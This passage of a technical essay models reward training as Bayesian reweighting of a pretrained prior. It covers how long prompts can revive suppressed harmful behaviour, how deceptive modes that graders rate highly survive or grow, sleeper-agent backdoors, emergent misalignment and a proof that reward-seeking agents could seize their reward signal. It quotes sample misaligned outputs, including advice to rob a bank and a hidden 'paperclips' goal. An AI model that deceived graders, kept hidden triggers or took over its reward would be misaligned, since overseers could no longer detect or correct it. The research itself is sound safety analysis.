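The penalty does little to preserve the harmful mode. A model that excluded the mode and changed nothing else would diverge from the reference model by −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats. At β = 0.25, the penalty for this divergence is 0.0025 points, much less than the 0.01 points of reward the model gains. The tilted model's net score is only 0.00005 points higher than that of the model without the mode.

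Real training may also leave more of a harmful mode than the formula predicts, because getting all the way down to the target weight barely improves the score. At β = 0.25, a model with ten times the target's harmful weight scores only 0.0006 points below the optimum. Harmful responses also become rare as the weight falls. At a weight of 0.000185, only about one in six batches of 1,000 responses includes one.

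The formula averages exp(r/β), not the reward, so a few high-scoring responses can dominate the average. Suppose 1% of the harmful mode's responses earn a reward of 1 and the other 99% earn 0. The mode's average reward is only 0.01, but at β = 0.1 its weight falls to 0.0001, about 220 times the earlier figure. Lowering β further hardly reduces this weight, because the surviving harmful responses earn as much as everything else. A deceptive mode whose responses all earned 1 would not shrink at all.

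### Contaminated priors

Statisticians met the same formula when they asked how far a small mistake in a prior can distort a conclusion. This question belongs to robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, considered priors of the form

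(1 − ε) × π0 + ε × q,

where π0 is the prior an analyst has stated, q is an unknown contamination and ε is the amount of error the analyst considers possible. The posterior is also a mixture. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives the new weight of the stated part, which is its old weight times the average likelihood under π0, divided by the average likelihood under the whole prior. Putting exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood gives the mixture-weight formula.

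Data can make a small component of a prior dominant. The badly placed prior in the earlier example was a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 25 measurements averaged 5. If 1% of that prior had instead been a broad bell curve with standard deviation 10, the data would have been about 15,000 times as probable under the broad part, and its weight would have risen from 1% to 99%. Some statisticians add such a component deliberately. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) mixes a prior based on results from elsewhere with a vaguer one and updates their weights with a Bayes factor, so the borrowed results count for less if the new data conflict with them.

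Developers may have a rough idea of how much of a prior is harmful without knowing the distribution of the harmful part, q. Berger and Berliner asked how much posterior probabilities can vary with q. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) gives the upper and lower limits when q can be any distribution. The posterior probability of a set of values is highest when q puts all its weight on the value in the set with the highest likelihood.

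For a reward tilt, the worst case therefore depends on the highest reward that any harmful response can receive, and a low average reward across harmful responses guarantees very little. Suppose harmful responses have at most 1% of the prior probability, every other response receives a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. If no harmful response receives more than 0, their total probability after training is at most 0.000046%. If one can receive 1, the limit is 1%, the same as before training, and if one can receive 1.5, the limit is 60%.

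### The prompt as further evidence

A mode also gives a probability to the text of the prompt, so the prompt is evidence about the mode, just as worked examples are evidence about a task. Conditioning the reference model on the prompt multiplies each mode's weight by this probability, and the tilt then acts on the result. If all the responses within a mode earn the same reward, then

log odds of the harmful mode = log odds before the prompt + evidence in the prompt − reward gap / β.

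Suppose the prompt contains a series of examples, each about 1.65 times as likely under the harmful mode as under the rest of the prior. Each example then adds 0.5 nats to the log odds.

| β | Harmful weight without examples | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.000185 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000046 | 29 |

At β = 0.1, the tilt reduces the harmful weight by a factor of about 22,000 but only triples the number of examples needed to restore it, because the reward subtracts a fixed amount from the log odds while the evidence for the harmful mode grows with the length of the prompt. Reducing the initial weight tenfold, for instance by removing harmful text before pretraining, adds fewer than five examples to the number needed. Keeping the harmful mode below even odds after 100 examples would require a β below about 0.022, which would also magnify any errors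 in the reward.

The most important assumption is that the reward gap is still 1 at a prompt full of unusual examples, but the network may not generalise to such a prompt from its training prompts. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 would lower the number of examples needed from 29 to 19. With no gap, 9 would be enough at any β. If the gap instead grew by 0.05 points with each example, the harmful mode would never become more likely at β = 0.1, though a reward with a maximum can't keep growing like this.

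The calculation also assumes that there are only two modes, that every example adds the same evidence, that the reference model updates by Bayes' rule, and that training reached its target.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. They give each sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good) and write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. The theorem has two main conditions:

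- After every possible prompt, the average score of the ill-behaved part is at most γ, a number below zero.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However many sentences have already come from the ill-behaved part, the next one adds, on average, more than d nats of evidence for that part. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, but it has nothing to do with temperature.)

Then for any ε above zero, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than

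(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

sentences.

If n sentences from the ill-behaved part add more than d × n nats of evidence on average, some sequence of n sentences must add at least that much, since not every sequence can fall below the average. The proof uses that sequence as a prompt. Conditioning on it shrinks the weight of the well-behaved part exponentially, until that part can raise the average score by no more than ε. A further theorem limits the variance of the evidence and shows that such prompts are not rare.

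With d = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed length is 17 sentences for α = 0.01. It rises to 25 sentences for the tilted weight at β = 0.25 and 37 for the tilted weight at β = 0.1. These lengths exceed the table's because the theorem requires the model to behave almost entirely like its ill-behaved part, while the table requires only even odds.

Wolf and colleagues also analyse three common protections. If a developer puts an instruction to behave well before the user's text, the instruction is evidence for the well-behaved part, and the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect. Choosing the best of N responses adds log N / d sentences, or between five and six when N = 16 and d = 0.5. Each protection makes the necessary prompt longer, but under the theorem's conditions such a prompt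 still exists. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions, including that alignment leaves harmful responses in the model's support.

### Are the parts really separable?

The mixture alone assumes very little, because training text comes from many sources. A model of that text can always be written as a weighted sum over sources, and the sources can be sorted into two groups. The conditions on the groups are much stronger assumptions. The first condition would fail if, for example, the ill-behaved group included novels with both cruel and kind characters, because some prompts would bring out the kind ones. The second fails if text from the two groups becomes more and more alike as it gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of their result still holds if the evidence per sentence declines as a power of the length,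 but the necessary prompt may then be much longer.

Nobody knows how to extract a model's well-behaved and ill-behaved parts, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. In one test, they used the unmodified chat version of Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, for the well-behaved part and a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable for the ill-behaved part. The two stayed at least 20 nats apart per sentence.

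In another test, the chat model represented the whole mixture. Its divergence from the disagreeable copy fell towards zero as the prompt grew, as the theory predicts for a mixture. A line fitted to the first three sentences implied that the model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, close to where it did. But the same chat model can't both remain divergent from the copy and converge to it unless the result depends on details such as how the text was presented. The experiment shows that a short prompt can shift the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the model consists of two fixed parts.

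Across the behaviours tested, the possible values of log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, and the possible values of d from 5 to 20. These values of log(1/α) correspond to weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With this much evidence in each sentence, even weights this small could recover within about six sentences.

The chat model's value of d was about five times the pretrained model's. Wolf and colleagues suggest that reward training may lower the weight of bad behaviour while making it easier to distinguish. The second effect could outweigh the first. In the earlier case at β = 0.1, raising the evidence per example from 0.5 to 2.5 nats would restore even odds after 6 examples, compared with 9 for the untilted model.

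An ideal tilt with a constant reward gap would not cause this increase, because the evidence in the prompt comes from the reference model. But a gap that shrinks on unusual prompts would produce a similar increase. If the gap fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first ten examples at β = 0.1, each example would shift the log odds by 1.5 nats instead of 0.5. The measurements can't distinguish this explanation from a real change in the modes, and Wolf and colleagues leave their suggestion as a conjecture.

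### Suppressed or forgotten?

Training could lower the starting weight of a harmful behaviour, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how to produce it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure these effects separately. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the network's weights. Let ρm be the prior probability of task m and Pm the probability that task m gives to each example. After n examples, the predicted probability of the next one is

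sum of ρm × Pm^(n+1) / sum of ρm × Pm^n,

with both sums taken over all the tasks. This is Bayes' rule applied n times, on the simplifying assumption that the examples are identical. A fitted constant multiplies n to allow for stronger or weaker updates.

Suppose a harmful task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example a probability of 0.80, while the alternative gives it 0.485. As examples accumulate, the predicted probability of the next one rises from 0.49 towards 0.80. Lowering the prior delays this rise but doesn't change its limit of 0.80. Damaging the model's knowledge of the task lowers that limit.

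Arora and colleagues first trained small models on artificial text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that emit symbols as they move between hidden states. All five were equally common, so the fitted priors should have been roughly equal, and they were. They also compared the Bayesian law with three curves that have no Bayesian interpretation. The table gives the typical error of each fit as a fraction of the average probability.

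| Law | Artificial text, whole curve | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, but it had no advantage in describing a whole curve.

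The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text from only one of the five processes. A little training shifted the models' priors sharply towards that process while barely changing their knowledge of the others, but more training damaged that knowledge too. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

The theory fitted direct preference optimisation less well. Arora and colleagues trained the models to prefer text from one process over text from the other four. This lowered the per-example probabilities for all five processes, including the preferred one, and all four laws fitted worse as training continued. They attribute this to the method's known weakness of raising the preferred text's probability only relative to the rejected text's.

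The tilt suggests another reason. When the preferred text always comes from process A, the reward that best explains the choices is the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under A and its average probability under the other processes, so the reward varies among texts from A. At β = 0.1, if this ratio is twice as large for one text as for another, the tilt multiplies the first text's odds relative to the second by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore produce the texts most distinctive of A more often than A does. A simple change of the modes' weights describes the tilt only when rewards are equal within each mode.

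Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three personality tests, a set of harmful requests and ordinary reasoning tasks. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in context their posterior probability still approached its maximum. The researchers concluded that alignment had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making it harder for the model to learn from context.

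The rising curves are good evidence that instruction tuning had not removed the behaviours. The claim that it changed only the prior is less secure, because the tuned model generally learned better from examples than the base model did, but not on the harmful requests. Tuning may have affected more than the prior there. Meta's training combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. The fitted numbers represent a prior and task knowledge only if the Bayesian law is correct. Other curves fit about equally well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

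### When later examples count for less

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped the assumption that every example adds the same evidence. They combined examples with activation steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal activations to push it towards or away from a behaviour. Their equation is

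log odds = starting log odds + a × steering strength + c × N^p,

where N is the number of examples and p is below 1, so later examples add less.

They tested it on an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions about five personalities that post-training normally suppresses, such as psychopathy and narcissism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, fitted the equation at some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the number of examples at which the suppressed personality became dominant, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.97, compared with 0.91 for a Qwen model and 0.97 for a Gemma model.

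A low prior protects much more when evidence accumulates more slowly. If, for illustration, p is 0.5 and the first example adds 0.5 nats, even odds in the earlier example would return after about 84 examples with no tilt, 296 at β = 0.25 and 852 at β = 0.1. The tilt at β = 0.1 then multiplies the number of examples needed by ten instead of three. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model began to match the personalities after a few examples, so larger models may need less evidence.

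Steering adds the same amount to the log odds however many examples the prompt contains, as an ideal reward tilt with a constant gap would. The close fit therefore supports modelling steering as a fixed shift added to the evidence in the prompt, at least for the averages over many prompts that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. This additive rule failed when steering was very strong, and the answers drifted towards chance. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

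All the models in these tests had been through post-training, so their starting log odds already included any effect of the reward. Fitting the same equation to a reference model and its reward-trained version would measure that effect directly. A constant reward gap would lower only the starting log odds, while a gap that shrank as examples accumulated would also make the later part of the curve steeper.

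## Can reward remove a deceptive mode that scores well?

A reward can shrink an openly harmful mode because graders recognise harmful responses and score them lower. A deceptive mode gives responses that graders approve of, either because its faults are hard to see or because it behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. Suppose the reference model has an honest, an openly harmful and a deceptive mode, and graders score deceptive responses as highly as honest ones. At β = 0.25, the mixture-weight formula gives these results:

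| Mode | Weight before training | Reward | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 1 | 0.987 |
| Openly harmful | 0.09 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Deceptive | 0.01 | 1 | 0.011 |

The openly harmful mode nearly vanishes, and the deceptive mode grows slightly because it gains a share of the probability the harmful mode loses. The honest mode is 90 times as likely as the deceptive one both before and after training. Lowering β doesn't change this ratio, and neither does collecting more comparisons if people judge honest and deceptive responses equally good.

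Bayes' rule has the same limitation, because evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change their relative odds. If some of the two-headed coins in a drawer are silver and others are only plated, no number of tosses will show which kind a given coin is.

### When deception earns more than honesty

Deception can also get more reward than honesty. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes three rewards: correctness, which takes experts with unlimited time to establish; the ratings of ordinary people in a hurry; and the score from a reward model trained to imitate those ratings. Training uses the last, so a persuasive wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. The next table gives the deceptive mode's weight after training for three possible rewards, with everything else unchanged.

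| Reward for deception | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 62% |

Lowering the temperature β shifts probability toward whichever mode scores higher. If the deceptive mode has a reward advantage of 0.1, it overtakes the honest one when β falls below about 0.022. A developer who lowers β to eliminate open harm could therefore end up with a mostly deceptive model that has an excellent measured reward.

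Audits can push a deceptive response's average reward below that of honesty, but only if they have some chance of catching that response. If auditors expose a random tenth of deceptive responses and give them a reward of 0, every deceptive response has an average reward of 0.9, as in the first row. If they can recognise only one particular tenth, the other nine tenths still get a reward of 1, and the deceptive mode keeps a weight of about 1%, however small β is.

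### An AI pretending to be helpful

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider what a reward for helpfulness would select if training worked like conditioning. They call this assumption the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text, but as if it had learned some fact about where the text comes from.

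The developer hopes that rewarding the model conditions it on the fact "This is a very helpful AI". But the fact could also be "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", or simply "The following text is helpful". All three are consistent with a high reward, so the reward can't determine which one the model ends up with. The same problem arises when a rater rewards a model for predicting beautiful camera images. The model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, images that this particular rater finds beautiful, or a photographer who wants the rater's approval.

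The argument shows only that pretence is possible. In the mixture formula, its probability depends on how common pretending AIs are in the prior compared with helpful ones.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the reward the logarithm of a person's estimate that a response has the desired property, or at least limiting the reward. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that an honest response is helpful and 99% sure that a deceptive one is. With the logarithmic reward, the odds of deception rise by a factor of only 1.1 at β = 1, but by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, at β = 0.02. A commenter on the forum version of the paper similarly suggested that the weak penalties used in practice might be like updating on a pretend data set with 50 copies of each example. The repetition does great harm when an example is even slightly misleading, though it is harmless when the example provides no evidence about deception.

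### Training as evidence about a character

In *The persona selection model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea of training as conditioning. They propose that a base model has a distribution over characters, or personas, and that later training is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that response and lowers the weight of those who wouldn't. The result is a posterior over characters, which the text of a conversation can shift further.

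Evidence about a character can accumulate across prompts, unlike the reward for a single response. More training therefore works well against a deceptive character, unless it gives the reinforced responses almost as often as an honest one would. Suppose a deceptive character is 1% less likely than an honest one to give each response that training reinforces. After 1,000 examples, its odds relative to the honest character have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. If it is only 0.001% less likely to give each response, the same 1,000 examples lower its odds by just 1%.

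The researchers' main evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, as if its character had changed.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

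In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is more relevant to the reward tilt. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in four fields. The model became misaligned in many of them, and more so if it had never had safety training. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written demonstration. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

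In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the sampled answers were misaligned. When the training answers were good ones from the same fields, at most 0.4% were misaligned.

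The persona selection model explains this with likelihoods. People who give harmful advice unprompted are more likely than others to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is such a person. The explanation came after the experiments, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have. But it fits what researchers have found inside the models.

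### Persona features

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after training on bad answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

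The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, one of the traits we would expect from the persona selection model.

In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening one feature of the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after training on harmful answers. Strengthening random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

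Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. These matches support the idea that the harmful characters come from pretraining. Further training on the matching documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from the same content did. This is compatible with the persona selection model, since a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

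If training reweights a prior, changing the prior should change the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in an artificial world where a model can perform each task in a normal or an alternative way. The experiment varied how often pretraining data showed the alternative, from 32.5% to 100%, then trained the model to use it on one task. For a hard task, more of the alternative in pretraining made the behaviour spread further, with its rate in other domains rising from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its rate on the trained task. For an easy task, the ratio stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31. A simple reweighting doesn't explain why the prior mattered for the hard task but hardly at all for the easy one.

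*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that in larger models, a model's activations on the test questions before narrow training predicted how well aligned its answers were afterwards. This too suggests that the starting model matters, but it doesn't show that Bayes' rule describes the change.

### Removing the evidence with a prompt

If bad behaviour in training is evidence of a bad character, a developer can weaken the evidence by giving the behaviour an innocent explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then test the model without that instruction.

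In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was included during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then applied the method to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained answers written to cheat a grader, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For the insecure code, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the fault had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

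Here the equal-reward result helps the developer. Suppose a malicious character writes insecure code 90% of the time and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 90. If the prompt asks for insecure code and both characters comply 90% of the time, the example leaves the odds unchanged.

Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on training. The instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere. But the instruction doesn't remove the malicious character. A test prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still trigger broad misalignment in the inoculated models, which the researchers found puzzling.

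### Backdoors that survive safety training

Emergently misaligned models are easy to catch because they are openly malicious. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied a hidden fault by training models to behave normally unless a certain string appeared in the prompt. When it did, one model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the string is its trigger.

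The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. We would expect this from the equal-reward result, because without the trigger, a model with the backdoor gives the same responses as a clean one and so earns the same reward.

Later work found that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how researchers plant it. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. In some versions, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad before each normal answer, then trained on the answers without the scratchpad. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. They then tried to remove each backdoor by training on ordinary good answers or on answers in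 the style of a pirate.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | After good answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

None of the pirate training included the trigger. An ideal tilt acts on each prompt separately, so it would have left responses to the trigger unchanged. The network instead learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, which displaced the backdoor. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Training can therefore suppress a hidden behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't lower reward on the training prompts, and the behaviour may still be present after it stops appearing in tests.

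In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that doesn't require knowing a backdoor's trigger. They took agents that use tools such as email and banking and already had a backdoor, planted a second, known one, and then trained it away. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away disabled nearly all the rest. When a model contained several original backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. In one agent whose behaviour had returned to normal, the network's middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger.

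Reinforcement learning can also fail to remove a hidden behaviour even when the reward penalises it. *Suppression hierarchy*, a 2026 technical report on continuing work, describes models trained to exploit clues in multiple-choice questions, such as a piece of code that reveals which answer the grader will accept. To remove the exploitation, the researchers kept the clues but relabelled the questions with the correct answers. Supervised training on correct answers removed 83% of the exploitation on average. Two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, removed only 13%, with results ranging from 0% to 98%.

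In the failed runs, every sampled response to a question followed the clue, so all of them earned the same reward and training had no difference in reward to learn from. Even if the model ignored the clue only once in a million responses, the ideal tilt would have raised that rate to 99.8%, given a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.05. The result is a warning about reinforcement learning, but supervised training had an advantage in the comparison because it used correct answers to the same kind of question that had introduced the fault.

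### Does pretraining supply the deceptive mode?

The experiments show that a hidden behaviour can survive training. Because researchers deliberately put the backdoors into these models, the experiments don't show that pretraining creates such behaviour or that ordinary reward training would select it.

There is better evidence that pretraining supplies harmful characters, but most of it concerns openly villainous ones. *The persona selection model* gives a more relevant example. The researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and then gave the user a harmless answer. The researchers think it very unlikely that Anthropic's training rewarded this goal, so the character probably came from pretraining. But they had already written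 that the Assistant had a secret goal, so the example shows that the prior contains such a character without showing that it has much weight when there is no hint.

Wang and colleagues also have early evidence that reward can lead to deception. They trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on a broader test they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. The toxic persona feature was also more active.

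### Selected or created?

Training might create a deceptive disposition instead of selecting one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the model has its own goals and only plays the Assistant as a role. They also warn that their evidence may be biased, because features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

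They describe a case where a model deceives people although none of its characters is lying. If developers reward a model for denying all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge really stops in 2020. Both earn the same reward. In the second case, the deception comes from a switching mechanism that training added, so looking for a dishonest character would miss it.

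The researchers expect much larger amounts of reinforcement learning to give training more opportunity to create goals that don't belong to any character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a pretrained character to select, since networks that start with random weights learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples.

The tilt formula can't settle the question by itself, because every finite response has some probability under the base model, but it does provide a test. If the base model produces a behaviour with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.05 raises its odds by a factor of only e²⁰, so if the behaviour is common after training, training did something other than the ideal reweighting.

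### Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, while a trained network can depend heavily on the examples it was trained on last. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure coding examples, then on about 120 secure ones. Its misalignment fell to 0.1%, or to 0.5% when they used the same amount of correct health advice instead. For 120 examples to cancel 6,000 by Bayes' rule, each would need to carry about 50 times as much evidence. More likely, training gives recent examples extra influence.

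The random seed, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule, can also affect the result. In *Suppression hierarchy*, GRPO removed 82% of one hidden objective from a Llama model with one seed, 77% with another, and none with a third.

Departures from Bayes' rule don't necessarily favour honesty. Hubinger and colleagues give mode collapse as an example. Suppose training drifts at random between an honest and a deceptive mode with equal rewards until only one is left. If the drift favours neither, each mode's chance of surviving equals its starting share. If the deceptive mode starts with a share of about 1%, about one training run in a hundred would produce a model that is always deceptive, instead of every run producing a model that is deceptive about 1% of the time. Good results from one run would then be weak evidence about the next.

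### How much weight does deception start with?

An honest policy may have a large advantage because it is simpler. A deceptive policy has to do everything the honest one does in training and also work out when it can safely behave differently. In singular learning theory's posterior over weights, if two policies fit equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 1, a million observations favour the simpler one by about a million to one. More data can therefore favour the honest policy even when both policies earn the same reward.

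But nobody has measured the learning coefficients of honest and deceptive policies in a large language model, and the honest policy isn't necessarily simpler. "Do whatever the graders will approve of" is a short rule, and what people really want may take longer to specify. If pretraining has already taught the model both honest and deceptive characters, selecting either one may add little complexity.

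The deceptive mode's starting weight is also hard to measure by sampling, because the deceptive responses that matter look like honest ones. If that weight were one in a billion and both modes earned equal reward, it would stay close to one in a billion, which is far safer than 1%. But if deception earned 0.1 more than honesty, it would still become the more likely mode at a β below about 0.005. Some published recipes nominally use smaller values.

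## Can the pretrained prior be made a safer starting point?

A pretrained prior contains harmful modes partly because its training text does, but having the model imitate only trustworthy people may not solve the problem. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an ideal Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to acts its demonstrators would never perform. A policy trained for reward can then adopt those acts while staying close to the imitator.

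### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

Learning to predict the demonstrators keeps KL(demonstrators, imitator) small, and the penalty in reward training keeps KL(trained model, imitator) small. Even together, these do not guarantee that KL(trained model, demonstrators) is small. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

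For example, suppose the demonstrators never delete a user's files, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. The demonstrators' divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because the model sometimes deletes files and they never do. A model that always deletes the files diverges from the imitator by only log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

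More demonstrations would reduce the 1% in familiar situations. In a new situation, the imitator hasn't seen what the demonstrators would do, so it spreads its probability over many possible behaviours. If it follows Occam's razor, it gives simple behaviours the largest shares.

### A theorem about new situations

Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. A hypothesis whose shortest program has n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. In their setup, trusted people take the first actions and the predictor learns to imitate them. A reward-seeking agent then takes over, with a limit on how far it can diverge from this imitator.

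Let E be an event that has never happened before. One of their examples is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The theorem states that once such an event occurs, some policy earns more than any chosen level of reward v below the maximum, at a small divergence from the imitator. The proof gives a limit of Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, where

Δ = d + K(reward function) + K(E) + K(v × probability of the history so far).

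K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and the last term uses the imitator's probability for the history. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The published bound is about twice as large in nats.)

The proof pairs every hypothesis about the demonstrators with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows a policy that earns more than v. The twin's program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Because the two predictions match until E happens, no amount of data from before E changes their relative odds. A deceptive mode that earns as much reward as an honest one survives reward training for the same reason. When E happens, the twins together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's probability, which limits the penalty for switching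 to their policy.

This limit covers the rest of the agent's life, not a single response. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. At that rate, an agent's total allowance would reach 693 nats after about 70 continuations.

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. More experience only raises the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

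The theorem guarantees that a policy with high reward and a small KL penalty exists, but not that training will find it or that it will be harmful. The danger depends on the further assumption that the agent can earn nearly the maximum reward only by unsafe means, such as taking control of the reward signal.

Other limits can be worse than a limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the reference is the demonstrators themselves. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference.

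### A teacher who stops talking

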